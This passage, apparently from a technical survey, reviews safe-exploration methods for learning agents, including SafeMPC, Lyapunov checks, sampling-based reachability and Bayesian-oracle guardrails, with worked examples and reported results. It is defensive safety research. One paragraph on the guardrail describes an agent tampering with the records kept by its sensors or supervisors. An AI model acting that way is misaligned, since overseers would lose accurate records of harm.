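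Suppose the agent knows that the current state lies in a region with centre $p$, and it plans a fixed action $u$. It first replaces $h$ with a straight-line approximation around $p$, whose slope is the matrix $A$. It then treats the learned error as constant across the region, equal to its value at the centre, $\mu(p,u)$. For each component of the state, this approximation to the next state is wrong by at most

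$$\beta\sigma(p,u)+L_g\|x-p\|+\tfrac12 L_{\nabla h}\|x-p\|^2 .$$

The first term is the uncertainty about $g$ at the centre. The second allows for changes in $g$ away from the centre. $L_g$ is the Lipschitz constant of $g$, the most that $g$ can change per unit of distance, and the bounded RKHS norm guarantees that this constant exists. The third term is the error from approximating $h$ by a linear function, where $L_{\nabla h}$ limits how fast the slope of $h$ can change.

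The regions are ellipsoids because an ellipsoid remains an ellipsoid under a linear map. The error terms form a box, which the agent encloses in a second ellipsoid. It then encloses the sum of the mapped ellipsoid and the error ellipsoid in a third, which becomes the region for the next state. Each enclosure includes some extra space. In two dimensions, for instance, the ellipse around the error box covers 57% more area than the box.

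### Five steps ahead

In one dimension the region is an interval, and the enclosures are exact. An interval of half-width $r_t$ becomes one of half-width

$$r_{t+1}=(|A|+L_g)\,r_t+\beta\sigma+\tfrac12L_{\nabla h}\,r_t^2 .$$

Suppose an unstable system has $A=1.2$, $L_g=0.1$ and $L_{\nabla h}=0.2$, and $\beta\sigma$ is 0.1 along the whole path. The agent knows its current state exactly, so $r_0=0$.

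| Steps ahead | Fixed actions | Fixed actions, half the model uncertainty | Actions with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

With fixed actions, each step multiplies the previous half-width by at least 1.3 before adding new uncertainty. If more data halve the model uncertainty, the half-width at step five also roughly halves, but it is back to 0.99 by step seven.

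Feedback helps much more. A fixed sequence of actions ignores the corrections that the agent will make when it drifts, so SafeMPC plans with rules of the form $u=K(x-p)+\bar u$, where the gain $K$ sets how strongly the agent corrects a deviation from the centre $p$ and $\bar u$ is the planned action at the centre. In the last column the gain is −0.7, and a unit of action moves the state by one unit, so the effective slope falls from 1.2 to 0.5. The Lipschitz terms grow a little because the action now varies across the region as well, but the half-width does not exceed 0.30 over any horizon.

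The follow-up paper *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) adds a second way to compute the regions, which also linearises the learned mean $\mu$. If the data show that $g$ has a slope of −0.1, the agent can reduce the 1.2 to 1.1 instead of adding a worst-case 0.1, though it must allow for changes in $\sigma$ across the region. This method needs Lipschitz constants only for functions that the agent can inspect, so it doesn't need $L_g$, the constant of the unknown function $g$.

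### One event covers every step

The theorem describes a single event, in which $g$ lies inside the band at every input. If that event occurs, a state in the first region must move to a state in the second, and so on. The probability of ever leaving the regions is therefore at most $\delta$, however many steps the plan has. If each of five steps instead had a separate 5% failure probability, adding these probabilities would guarantee only a 75% chance of success for the whole plan.

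This is also why SafeMPC doesn't need the independence assumption behind chained predictions. In the earlier lane example, chaining missed most of the drift caused by a constant pull. The recursion above, with $A=0.95$ and no other error terms, gives a long-run half-width of $20\beta\sigma$, which equals the full drift.

The event also covers all actions, so the agent can search thousands of plans and choose the one that looks best without weakening the guarantee. The event must also cover every update of the model, because the agent replans as data arrive. The computable $\beta_n$ above explicitly accounts for these updates.

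### A way back from every state

Even if the regions for the next five steps are safe, there may be no safe action at the sixth. Koller and colleagues therefore assume that the designer supplies a safe set of states and a backup policy that keeps the system inside it. For a car, the backup policy might hold it near the centre of the lane at low speed. A plan of $T$ steps is admissible only if every region satisfies the safety constraints and the last one lies entirely within the safe set. If the safe set extended 0.5 on either side of the plan's endpoint in the example above, plans with fixed actions could be at most three steps long, while plans with feedback could be any length.

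After each action the agent looks for a new plan. If it finds none, it takes the next action of the old plan, which still leads back to the safe set, and switches to the backup policy on arrival. The agent starts in the safe set, and after each action it has either a new return path or the rest of the old one. By induction, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the system satisfies its constraints for as long as it operates. The safety mode of Risk-aware Cautious RL, the count-based method from earlier, has no such guarantee.

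The 2019 paper relaxes the condition on the safe set by letting the backup policy leave the set temporarily, as long as it never violates the constraints. Finding a suitable set and policy is still difficult for general systems, as the 2018 paper acknowledges.

A return path is too short to be a good guide to long-term reward. A car, for example, can brake in far less time than it takes to judge the best line through a bend. SafeMPC therefore plans a second, longer path for performance, using ordinary approximate predictions, and requires both paths to start with the same action. Koller and colleagues give an example in which replacing the best but unsafe action with the closest safe one fails. An agent at position 0 can move one place left, stay, or move one place right. Moving left has the lowest cost but is unsafe, while moving right has the next lowest cost and is safe. The closest safe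 action to moving left is staying, so the agent would stay at 0 forever, whereas planning both paths together makes it move right.

### Pendulum and cart tests

Both papers tested SafeMPC on a simulated inverted pendulum that weighs 0.15 kg and is 0.5 m long. Its motor is too weak to bring it back upright once it tilts past a certain angle. The prior model used too low a mass and left out friction, and the Gaussian process started with 25 measurements from inside the safe set. The aim was to learn as much as possible about the dynamics while always keeping a return path.

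In the first test, the agent could restart from any state and took 300 measurements. With a one-step return path, it stayed close to the safe set and soon stopped learning much. Four steps worked best. With five, the last region was often too large to fit in the safe set, which slowed early exploration. In the second test, the agent ran for 200 steps without restarts, and a four-step return path again worked best. Adding a five-step performance path increased the information gained at every return-path length except one. In the 2019 paper, return paths of three and four steps performed about equally after 50 steps, but four was clearly better after 200, because the longer path became useful only once the model had improved.

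The papers evaluate these runs by information gained and do not report the number of falls. The 2019 paper also tests safety on a cart that balances a pole while moving along a rail. The cart starts at −2, its goal is 2.6 and the rail ends at 3, so it has little room to overshoot. Each agent had eight episodes of 50 steps, and the researchers repeated the experiment six times. The baseline planned only the performance path and limited the estimated probability of violating a constraint. SafeMPC added a two-step return path.

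| Length of performance path | Failed episodes, baseline | Failed episodes, SafeMPC | Final cost, baseline | Final cost, SafeMPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

The cost is based on squared distance from the goal in the last episode and excludes failed runs. With a long performance path, SafeMPC avoided every failure, and its cost was only slightly higher. With shorter paths it was safe but barely completed the task. The baseline failed with a five-step path because that was too short to show an action's later consequences, and with a 15-step path because the planner often found no solution and had nothing to fall back on. Some of SafeMPC's advantage may therefore come from having a fallback rather than from its conservative regions.

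No failures in 48 episodes is also compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.9%, by the credible bound for harmless trials given earlier. More importantly, neither paper used the theorem's multiplier in its tests. Koller and colleagues considered it conservative and set $\beta=2$ instead, so the proof does not cover these runs. The pendulum's safe set in both papers and the backup policies in the 2019 paper also came from knowledge of the true system, which a real agent would not have.

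### Going downhill instead of looking ahead

The value $\beta=2$ came from an earlier paper, *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017), which uses the same kind of band but avoids many-step prediction. Its main tool is a Lyapunov function $v(x)$, which is zero at a goal state and positive everywhere else, like the height above the bottom of a bowl. If one step of the policy lowers $v$ from every state in the set $\{x: v(x)\le c\}$ other than the goal, a system that starts in this set never leaves it and eventually reaches the goal. Checking one step from each of these states therefore gives a guarantee for an unlimited horizon.

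The agent doesn't know the next state exactly, so it uses an upper bound on the next value of $v$. It also cannot check infinitely many states, so it checks a grid that has a point within distance $\tau$ of every state and requires a larger decrease to cover the gaps:

$$v(\mu(x,u))+L_v\beta\sigma(x,u)<v(x)-L_{\Delta v}\,\tau .$$

Here $L_v$ is the Lipschitz constant of $v$, and $L_{\Delta v}$ combines it with those of the dynamics and the policy.

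For example, suppose the policy is predicted to move $x$ to $0.8x$, with $\beta\sigma=0.05$, and let $v(x)=x^2$ for states between −1 and 1. Then $L_v=2$ and $L_{\Delta v}=3.6$. With $\tau=0.01$, the condition becomes $0.36x^2>0.136$, which holds only when $|x|$ exceeds 0.61. Closer to the goal, the predicted decrease in $v$ is too small relative to the uncertainty. The method therefore needs an initial policy already known to be safe near the goal. A finer grid helps only slightly, since even $\tau=0$ gives a threshold of 0.53. The number of grid points also grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

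After each update, the agent looks for the policy with the largest set that passes the check. It then takes measurements only where the next state is certain to stay in that set, which improves the model and allows a larger set next time. In a simulated test, Berkenkamp and colleagues trained a neural network policy to balance a pendulum, and the pendulum never fell.

The 2017 method requires a suitable Lyapunov function, but the value function from reinforcement learning can serve as one if every state other than the goal has a positive cost. SafeMPC requires a safe set and a new plan at every step, but it lets the system leave the set to collect data. With some extra conditions, stability regions like those from the 2017 method could provide SafeMPC's safe set.

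### Making sure the agent learns

SafeMPC's theorem does not guarantee learning, because an agent that followed the backup policy forever would still satisfy it. Prajapat and colleagues fill this gap in a 2025 paper, presented at NeurIPS as *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models*. Their previous work, *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024), guaranteed exploration when the constraints were unknown, but it required exact knowledge of the dynamics to steer the agent to informative states. The new method learns the dynamics from a single run without restarts and allows bounded noise in the system itself.

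The method is pessimistic about safety, permitting a policy only if it satisfies the constraints and ends in the safe set under every function in the confidence set and every possible noise value. The agent explores optimistically, looking among these policies for one that, under at least one plausible function, would reach a poorly understood input, meaning one where the full width of the band is at least $\epsilon_d$.

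The agent may never reach that input, because the true dynamics may take it elsewhere. It still learns something. If the band were narrower than a smaller tolerance $\epsilon_c$ along the whole path actually taken, then after $h$ steps the real and planned paths could differ by at most

$$(\epsilon_c+\bar\eta)(1+L+\dots+L^{h-1}),$$

where $\bar\eta$ is the largest possible noise and $L$ the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics under the policy. A larger gap means that the agent passed through an input where the band was wider than $\epsilon_c$. A smaller gap means that it came close to the target, where the band is also wide. Prajapat and colleagues guarantee this by choosing

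$$\epsilon_d=\epsilon_c+L_w(\epsilon_c+\bar\eta)(1+L+\dots+L^{H-1}),$$

where $L_w$ limits how fast the band's width changes and $H$ is the length of the plan.

Under this formula, $\epsilon_d$ can grow quickly with the length of the plan. With $L=1.3$, $L_w=0.1$, $\epsilon_c=0.01$ and no noise, $\epsilon_d$ is 0.019 for a five-step plan and 0.64 for a 20-step plan. With the longer plan, the agent can stop exploring while the band is still 64 times wider than $\epsilon_c$. Noise also limits how small $\epsilon_d can be. If $\bar\eta$ is 0.01, $\epsilon_d$ cannot fall below 0.009 over five steps or 0.63 over 20, however small $\epsilon_c$ is.

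Exploration ends when no permissible policy can reach a poorly understood input. Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent is safe throughout and stops after a finite number of rounds. Halving $\epsilon_c$ at least roughly quadruples their upper bound on that number. By then the agent has certified, possibly after a short move within the safe set, every policy that meets two conditions. The policy must be safe under the true dynamics with a small margin, and a continuous series of equally safe policies must connect it to one already certified. The second condition is unavoidable because an agent that acts safely cannot find a better policy if every route to it from the known policies passes through unsafe ones.

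An agent with only one task would waste time by learning everything it can safely learn. The paper's second algorithm, SageDynX, compares the best return that any plausible function allows with a pessimistic estimate of the best return the agent can already obtain safely. It stops when the two are close, even if parts of the dynamics are still unknown. After an informative measurement, it also replans from the agent's current state. The agent always has a path back but usually doesn't take it. The proof of near-optimal return also assumes that the agent already knows the dynamics inside the safe set to within $\epsilon_c$.

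The assumptions about the safe set are also stricter than SafeMPC's. Under every plausible function, the agent must be able to travel between any two states in the set within a fixed time without leaving it. Prajapat and colleagues report rapid convergence without loss of safety in car racing and drone flight with aerodynamic effects. For these tests, they replaced the full confidence set with a finite number of functions drawn from the Gaussian process.

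## Checking a policy against several plausible models

The car-racing and drone tests above used a finite number of sampled functions in place of the full confidence set, and the same idea gives a simple safety check. The agent keeps several models of the dynamics, simulates a policy in each one, and accepts the policy only if it is safe in all of them. Each simulated path uses one model from start to finish, so an error in the model persists as it would in reality. A penalised average like Moldovan and Abbeel's instead merges the models into one and subtracts an allowance for uncertainty.

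In the earlier lane example, chaining the averaged model gave a 0.09% chance of the car being beyond a wall. But 45% of the plausible models have a constant pull stronger than 0.75, which eventually carries the car past a wall. If the agent draws five models at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one has such a pull, in which case the agent rejects the policy.

A few models drawn at random from the posterior will often miss a rare danger. If a cable has a 4% posterior probability of always snapping, five draws miss the snapping model 82% of the time. The agent needs 74 draws to include it with 95% probability. For a model with small posterior probability $p$, the same 95% requires about $3/p$ draws.

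### One model per episode

*Performance and safety of Bayesian model predictive control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2020) presents Cautious Bayesian MPC, which draws only one model from the posterior at the start of each episode and plans with it until the episode ends. The method combines Strens's posterior sampling with model predictive control, and it takes no more computation while acting than ordinary control with one model. However, the agent never checks its plan against the other models. In the cable example, it would have a 96% chance of relying on the cable in its first episode.

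The caution comes from a safety margin. The planner works with limits that are tighter than the real ones by at least $m$, and it pays a penalty of at least $w$ for each unit by which a state exceeds them. A state that breaks the real limit therefore costs at least $wm$. If the reward at each of $T$ steps lies between $-R$ and $R$, breaking the limit can gain at most $2TR$ in reward. Wabersich and Zeilinger choose

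$$w\ge\frac{2TR+r}{m},$$

so every unsafe episode loses at least $r$ compared with a controller that knows the true model. The number of unsafe episodes among the first $N$ is then at most the total expected regret divided by $r$, rounded up.

An episode counts as unsafe here if it breaks a limit in expectation. The proof also assumes that a controller with the true model would stay within the tightened limits on average. Under the paper's conditions, regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the share of unsafe episodes falls towards zero, but their number can keep rising. If the regret bound were $5r\sqrt N$, for example, it would allow up to 50 unsafe episodes in the first 100 and up to 500 in the first 10,000. A larger $r$ may not help much, because it requires a larger penalty, which makes each violation add more to the regret.

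Wabersich and Zeilinger compared Cautious Bayesian MPC with a controller that plans with the posterior mean. In 100 simulated versions of a network of 100 cooling units, both kept every temperature within its limit, and Cautious Bayesian MPC had almost 50% less regret. In a drone search task with unknown winds, it violated the constraints more in the early episodes because it explored more. Its total regret then levelled off while the other controller's kept growing, but the early violations make the method a poor fit for a machine that a single violation could destroy.

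### How many draws before one is close

A check against several models can aim to make every episode safe, including the first. No finite set of randomly sampled functions will contain the true dynamics, so a guarantee needs at least one function that is close enough to them. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, calculate how many functions must be sampled to get one. They assume, as SafeMPC does, that the true function is fixed and has a bounded RKHS norm. Older scenario methods, which also test plans on sampled models, assume that the true function comes from the same distribution as the samples.

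The calculation starts from the small-ball probability. This is the chance that a function $g$, drawn from a Gaussian process with mean zero, stays within a tolerance $\zeta$ of zero at every input:

$$\Pr\left(\sup_z|g(z)|<\zeta\right)=e^{-\varphi(\zeta)} .$$

The small-ball exponent $\varphi(\zeta)$ grows as the tolerance shrinks. The agent needs a draw close to the true function rather than to zero, which is less likely. If the true function differs from the prior mean by a function with norm at most $B$, the probability falls by a factor of at most $e^{B^2/2}$. A state with $D$ components needs $D$ independent draws that are all close at once, so the probability that one complete model is close is at least

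$$p=e^{-D\left(B^2/2+\varphi(\zeta)\right)} .$$

The chance that $M$ models all miss is at most $(1-p)^M$. Setting this to $\delta$ gives the sample size that Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use for models drawn from the prior:

$$M\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p)} .$$

With $\delta=0.05$, $B=2$ and $\varphi(\zeta)=3$, a draw has a 5% chance of staying near zero everywhere. Allowing for the unknown true function multiplies this by 0.135, which leaves a chance of 1 in 148 for each component of the state.

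| State dimensions | Chance that one model is close | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 148 | 444 |
| 2 | 1 in 22,000 | 66,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 3.3 million | 9.8 million |
| 4 | 1 in 485 million | 1.45 billion |

A stricter tolerance $\zeta$ raises these numbers further. For the smooth kernel in the earlier table of Gaussian process predictions, the bound on the number of models grows faster than any fixed power of $1/\zeta$. For the rougher Matérn kernels, it grows exponentially in a power of $1/\zeta$. Vignola and colleagues call the formula a conservative worst-case bound, which they need because it must cover every function the norm allows.

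### Regions around sampled paths

Prajapat and colleagues draw their models from the posterior, which the data have already moved towards the true dynamics, and use them to bound where the system can go. Suppose one model is within $\epsilon$ of the true dynamics at every input and the noise never exceeds $\bar w$. If the system and the model start in the same state and take the same actions, their paths differ after $k$ steps by at most $(\epsilon+\bar w)(1+L+\dots+L^{k-1})$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics. This bound has the same form as the one in the earlier guarantee of safe exploration.

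A ball of this radius around the close model's state must contain the true state. The agent does not know which model is the close one, so it puts a ball around every sampled path and requires all the balls to be safe.

SafeMPC multiplies its whole model uncertainty in a similar way, whereas this method multiplies only the small error left by sampling. Both still grow exponentially with the number of steps. With $L=1.3$, the sum of powers of $L$ is 9.0 after five steps and 630 after 20. An uncertainty of 0.1 therefore grows to 0.9 after five steps and 63 after 20, while a sampling error of 0.001 grows to 0.009 and 0.63.

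Prajapat and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated car making a 51-step lane change. They used 200, 20,000 and 20 million sampled models. The regions became tighter as the number of models rose, and fitted inside the track when there were enough. SafeMPC's ellipsoids were extremely conservative within 14 steps and became too large to compute over longer horizons.

In a pendulum test, 70 models were enough for 99.9% confidence with a tolerance of 0.002. This implies that each draw had roughly a one-in-ten chance of being close, far better than the chances in the table. The Gaussian process had 36 training points spread over the relevant region, and the researchers estimated the small-ball probability by sampling instead of deriving an upper bound on the exponent. The pendulum stayed within its limits and reached the upright position, but each planning iteration took about 105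 milliseconds. That is seven times the 15-millisecond time step, so this version would be too slow to control a real pendulum.

After each new observation, the agent discards any model whose predictions change by more than a close model's could. The close model always passes this test. Discarding the others reduces unnecessary caution, and it is also needed to prove that if a safe plan exists at one step, one also exists at the next. Like SafeMPC, the method requires a final region in which the system can stay safely.

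### One policy, many constraints

Vignola and colleagues apply the same sampling result to reinforcement learning with a budget on expected cost. Before learning begins, their algorithm draws $M$ models. In episode $n$ it looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward in the posterior mean model $\mu_n$, subject to

$$J_c(\pi,f_n^m)\le d-\Delta_\zeta\quad\text{for every } m=1,\dots,M .$$

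Here $J_c(\pi,f_n^m)$ is the policy's expected total cost in the $m$-th model, $d$ is the budget, and $\Delta_\zeta$ is a margin for the gap between the closest model and the true function. After each episode, wherever a model lies outside the new Gaussian process confidence band, the algorithm moves it to the nearest edge. If the true function is inside the band, this can only bring the model closer to the true function.

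The margin follows from the effect of a small one-step error. An error of size $e$ shifts the distribution of the next state, and with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma_w$ this changes the expected future cost by at most $TC_{\max}e/\sigma_w$, where $T$ is the episode length and $C_{\max}$ the highest cost per step. The close model's error is at most $\zeta\sqrt D$ at each of the $T$ steps, so

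$$\Delta_\zeta=\zeta\sqrt D\,\frac{T^2C_{\max}}{\sigma_w} .$$

Doubling the episode length quadruples the margin. More noise reduces it, because noise makes two nearby models harder to tell apart. For a two-dimensional state, 50 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, keeping the margin below 1 requires a tolerance of about 0.00003. The exponent of 3 in the worked example would then mean that a random draw has a 5% chance of staying within that tolerance of the prior mean everywhere. This is plausible only if the prior model is extremely accurate, so realistic sample sizes could be far larger than those in the table.

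The safety theorem states that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, in every episode, every policy that passes all $M$ checks is within the true budget. One $\delta$ covers the chance that no sampled model is close, and the other covers the chance that the true function leaves the confidence band. With $\delta=5\%$, the guarantee holds with probability at least 90%. The designer must also be able to find at least one policy that is safe, with some margin, for every function in the initial band.

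The theorem guarantees safety without any learning, provided that the algorithm clips models drawn from the prior to the initial band. Later data only make the check less restrictive. The guarantee covers only expected cost, so individual episodes can exceed the budget.

### Exploring only when the best policy teaches too little

Many algorithms encourage exploration by adding a bonus to the reward for visiting uncertain states, and the designer has to choose its size. Vignola and colleagues use a constraint instead. Let $J_s(\pi,\mu_n)$ be the total posterior standard deviation that the agent expects to meet along its path in the mean model. The policy must satisfy

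$$J_s(\pi,\mu_n)\ge\frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma_w}{2G_{\max}T\beta_n},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the desired accuracy, $G_{\max}$ is the larger of the maximum reward and cost per step, and $\beta_n$ is the confidence band's multiplier. If the most rewarding safe policy is already informative enough, the constraint changes nothing. Otherwise the agent gives up some reward to learn more.

Exploration ends when no safe policy meets the threshold. By then the agent has learned the dynamics well along every path a safe policy would take, so the expected cost of any such policy under the sampled models is within $\varepsilon$ of its expected cost in the true system. The agent then drops the exploration constraint and chooses the safe policy with the highest predicted reward.

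Vignola and colleagues prove that this happens after at most about $C\gamma^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $C$ depends on the problem and $\gamma$ is the most information the data collected by then could provide. Halving $\varepsilon$ at least quadruples this bound. The final policy's reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best among policies that meet a slightly stricter budget and, as with SageDynX, connect to a known safe policy through a continuous series of equally safe ones.

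### Thirty models in practice

Vignola and colleagues used 30 models in the Gaussian process experiments to match the computation used by ActSafe, an earlier method that also tightens constraints to allow for model uncertainty and begins by exploring without regard to reward. With the norm bound in the worked example, 30 models would be too few to satisfy the formula at any tolerance, because a two-dimensional state requires at least 163 even if the small-ball exponent is zero.

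On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the method stayed within its cost budget in every training episode over five random seeds and came close to the best return. Checking policies against only the posterior mean model led to budget violations on both tasks. On the pendulum, the method also reached a good policy sooner than ActSafe did, whether ActSafe began with three or five episodes of pure exploration.

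These main runs drew every transition independently from the posterior instead of holding each model fixed. This is the same shortcut that fails in the lane example, and Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover it. In a separate comparison, holding models fixed gave similar returns. Neither independent transitions nor fixed models drawn from the prior caused any violations. With fixed models redrawn from the posterior in each episode, the cart exceeded its budget of 1.5 by an average of 0.006, and the reported spread is consistent with a violation in only one of the five seeds. Two tasks and five seeds are too few to establish that the shortcut is safe elsewhere.

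For larger problems, Vignola and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with five neural networks and estimate the policy's cost separately for each. They describe this version as a heuristic that the theorems do not cover. It first trains on existing data, because networks trained from scratch have poorly calibrated uncertainty. In five simulated environments, with 25 runs in each, it met the cost limit in every training episode. It also achieved higher reward than the safe baselines, including SOOPER, a recent method that adds a pessimistic penalty to the cost. In the cart-pole task, using more networks widened the safety margin and slightly reduced performance.

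They also tested the five-network version on a remote-controlled race car that had to avoid tyres, with control decisions made 60 times a second. The cost measured energy lost in collisions, and the budget allowed light contact with the tyres, so the experiment tested limiting damage rather than avoiding every collision. A safe but mediocre policy first supplied 25,000 real transitions. Over the next 75 episodes, repeated with three seeds, the car improved on that policy and kept its average cost within the budget. Averaging the networks' cost estimates led to higher costs.

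### Consulting every credible theory

If the designer can list the possible models, the agent can check all those that still have enough posterior probability and need not rely on random draws. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, develop this idea for general theories of how the world produces data. In a Markov decision process, a theory $\tau$ can simply be a transition model, with harm judged at the next state:

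$$P(\text{harm}\mid s,a,\tau)=\sum_{s'}P_\tau(s'|s,a)\,P_{\text{harm}}(s') .$$

Here $P_{\text{harm}}(s')$ is the probability that state $s'$ counts as harmful. The aim is to bound this sum under the true theory $\tau^*$, which the agent doesn't know. A guardrail, which filters the agent's actions, can then reject any action whose bound exceeds a chosen limit.

For independent observations from a fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues select a cautious theory, the one that maximises posterior probability times predicted harm. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, the harm predicted by the cautious theory cannot be lower than the true harm. If it were, the cautious theory would have both a lower posterior and a lower predicted harm than the true theory, so its product would be lower and it would not have been selected.

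Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 10% and gives an action a 50% chance of harm, while a rival has a posterior of 90% and gives the action a 10% chance of harm. Multiplying posterior by harm probability gives 5% for the true theory and 9% for the rival, so the search chooses the rival and returns a harm probability of 10%. When the true theory's posterior exceeds one sixth, the search switches to it and returns 50%. The theorem guarantees that the bound eventually holds permanently, but sets no time limit for this, so it offers no protection early in learning.

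Independence is also unrealistic for a learning agent, whose past observations influence its actions and therefore its future data. For dependent data, Bengio and colleagues use a property of the inverse posterior, $W_t=1/P(\tau^*\mid\text{data})$. Let $\bar P(z)$ be the probability that the averaged model gives to the next observation $z$. Bayes' rule multiplies $W_t$ by $\bar P(z)/P_{\tau^*}(z)$, and the expected value of this factor under the true theory is

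$$\sum_z P_{\tau^*}(z)\,\frac{\bar P(z)}{P_{\tau^*}(z)}=\sum_z\bar P(z)\le 1,$$

where the sums include only observations that are possible under the true theory. So $W_t$ never rises on average. By Ville's inequality, a positive quantity with this property has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The true theory's posterior therefore has at most a probability $\delta$ of ever falling below $\delta$ times its prior. This covers every future step, however the agent chooses its actions, provided that the true theory has some prior weight.

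Suppose the true theory has a prior of 1% and $\delta=5\%$. With at least 95% probability, its posterior never falls below 0.05%. The agent doesn't know which theory is true, so it must consult every theory with a posterior of at least 0.05% and use the highest harm probability any of them gives. Up to 2,000 theories could qualify at once. If the true theory's prior were one in a million, the limit would be 20 million. The paper's exact rule ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. With $\alpha$ just under 0.05%, this includes every theory that meets the threshold.

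### Why the credible set is overcautious

A single theory with a posterior of 0.06% can block an action by predicting that harm is certain, although it would add only 0.06 percentage points to the averaged probability of harm. The theory may also stay in the set indefinitely. Suppose it makes the same predictions as the true theory except about one untried action, which it wrongly predicts will be deadly. As long as the agent avoids that action, both theories predict the data equally well, so the ratio of their posteriors never changes, however much data the agent collects about other actions.

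Keeping theories that the data cannot rule out can also be useful. Bengio and colleagues consider a false theory that counts harm only if the agent's sensors or supervisors record it. This theory matches the true one until the recording process fails, so ordinary data cannot distinguish them. With a small enough $\alpha$, both are very likely to remain in the set until then. If the true theory treats tampering with the records as harmful, the agent can avoid tampering even at the first opportunity.

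Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated set of ten actions whose rewards depended on a hidden list of ten binary values. This gave 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at the start. The system exploded if a reward exceeded a threshold, so the actions with the highest expected rewards were also the most dangerous. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps for each setting.

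With a small $\alpha$, the guardrail for dependent data rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed much like the averaged prediction, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer. The guardrail for independent data was about as cautious as the dependent-data guardrail with a small $\alpha$, though the experiment violated its assumptions.

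The theorem applies only at the cautious end of this range. Each theory's prior is about 0.1%, so a 95% guarantee needs $\alpha$ below 0.005%, and above 0.1% the theorem guarantees nothing. In the experiment, the bound held more often at larger $\alpha$ than the theorem guarantees, but mainly for less dangerous actions. When an action's true explosion probability was 50%, a large $\alpha$ usually gave too low an estimate.

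Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, which would supply evidence about actions the agent would not try itself. A computer can check every theory when there are only 1,024, but they also leave open how to estimate the posteriors and search for cautious theories efficiently in realistic problems.

### Harm after the next step

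The guardrail limits harm at each step, but the total risk can still be high. Bengio and colleagues note that if every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 steps would be about 93%. With a 10% limit, even a guardrail that knew the true theory therefore allowed many explosions. The confidence level does not weaken over time in this way, because it applies to a single event that covers every step, as in SafeMPC.

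A one-step check also misses harm that is already unavoidable but not immediate. A car speeding towards a cliff has almost no chance of falling at the next step until it reaches the edge. The guardrail would approve each action until braking could no longer help, and then reject them all. In the bandit experiment, the episode ended when the guardrail rejected every action, but rejecting every action would not stop a moving car.

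Since each theory is a complete transition model, the agent could look further ahead. It could define harm as entering an unsafe state within the next 25 steps under a particular policy, calculate the probability of harm under each credible theory, and take the highest. The bound would still hold, because it requires only that the true theory be in the set. However, if the policy has a 1% hazard at every step under any credible theory, the risk under that theory becomes 22% over 25 steps, so the agent would reject more policies at the same limit. It would also have to simulate each policy it considered under every credible theory.

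## What the guarantees assume about the world

Most of the safety theorems described so far use the same argument, whether the agent computes ellipsoids, samples models or checks a Lyapunov function. It has four premises:

1. The true dynamics belong to the class of models that the agent considers, and the designer knows the constants that define the class, such as a norm bound, a limit on slopes and the size of the noise.
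2. The recorded state contains everything that affects the next state, apart from independent noise, and the dynamics do not change while the agent learns.
3. The designer can supply a policy, or a region of states, that is safe from the start.
4. The agent knows which states are unsafe or what they cost, and it observes harm correctly.

If the first two premises hold, the true dynamics stay inside the agent's confidence set with probability at least $1-\delta$. The safe start gives the agent an option that is safe under every model in that set. If the agent is also right about what counts as harm, it therefore stays safe with probability at least $1-\delta$.

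The number $\delta$ covers only the chance of misleading data, not the chance that a premise is false. Suppose a designer sets $\delta$ to 1% and thinks there is a 90% chance that all four premises are true. The argument then supports a probability of safety of about 89% (0.9 × 0.99). Lowering $\delta$ to 0.01% raises this only to about 90%.

### The model class must contain the truth

The theorems for SafeMPC, the 2017 Lyapunov method and Prajapat and colleagues' methods assume a known bound $B$ on the norm of the unknown dynamics. Vignola and colleagues assume a bound for each component of the state, as does *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025). *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), which introduced SOOPER, also assumes known Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, reward and cost. Intervals from transition counts need no norm bound,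 but they can't generalise from one input to another.

Suppose a robot measures the sideways force on its arm at positions 0 and 1 and reads zero both times. With the kernel $e^{-(z-z')^2/2}$, the smallest-norm function that fits these readings is zero everywhere, so the confidence band is centered on zero. But a magnet halfway between the two positions could exert a force of 1 there, and any function that is zero at both ends and 1 in the middle has a norm of at least 5.7. If the designer assumed a norm bound of $B=5$, the band's half-width at the midpoint is 0.87, which excludes the magnet's force, while $B=6$ gives a half-width of 1.05, which includes it. The readings could be zero with or without the magnet, so they can't show which bound is right.

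More measurements narrow the gaps but do not solve the problem. If $s$ is the smallest-norm function that fits a set of exact measurements, then the true function $f$ satisfies

$$\|f\|^2=\|s\|^2+\|f-s\|^2 .$$

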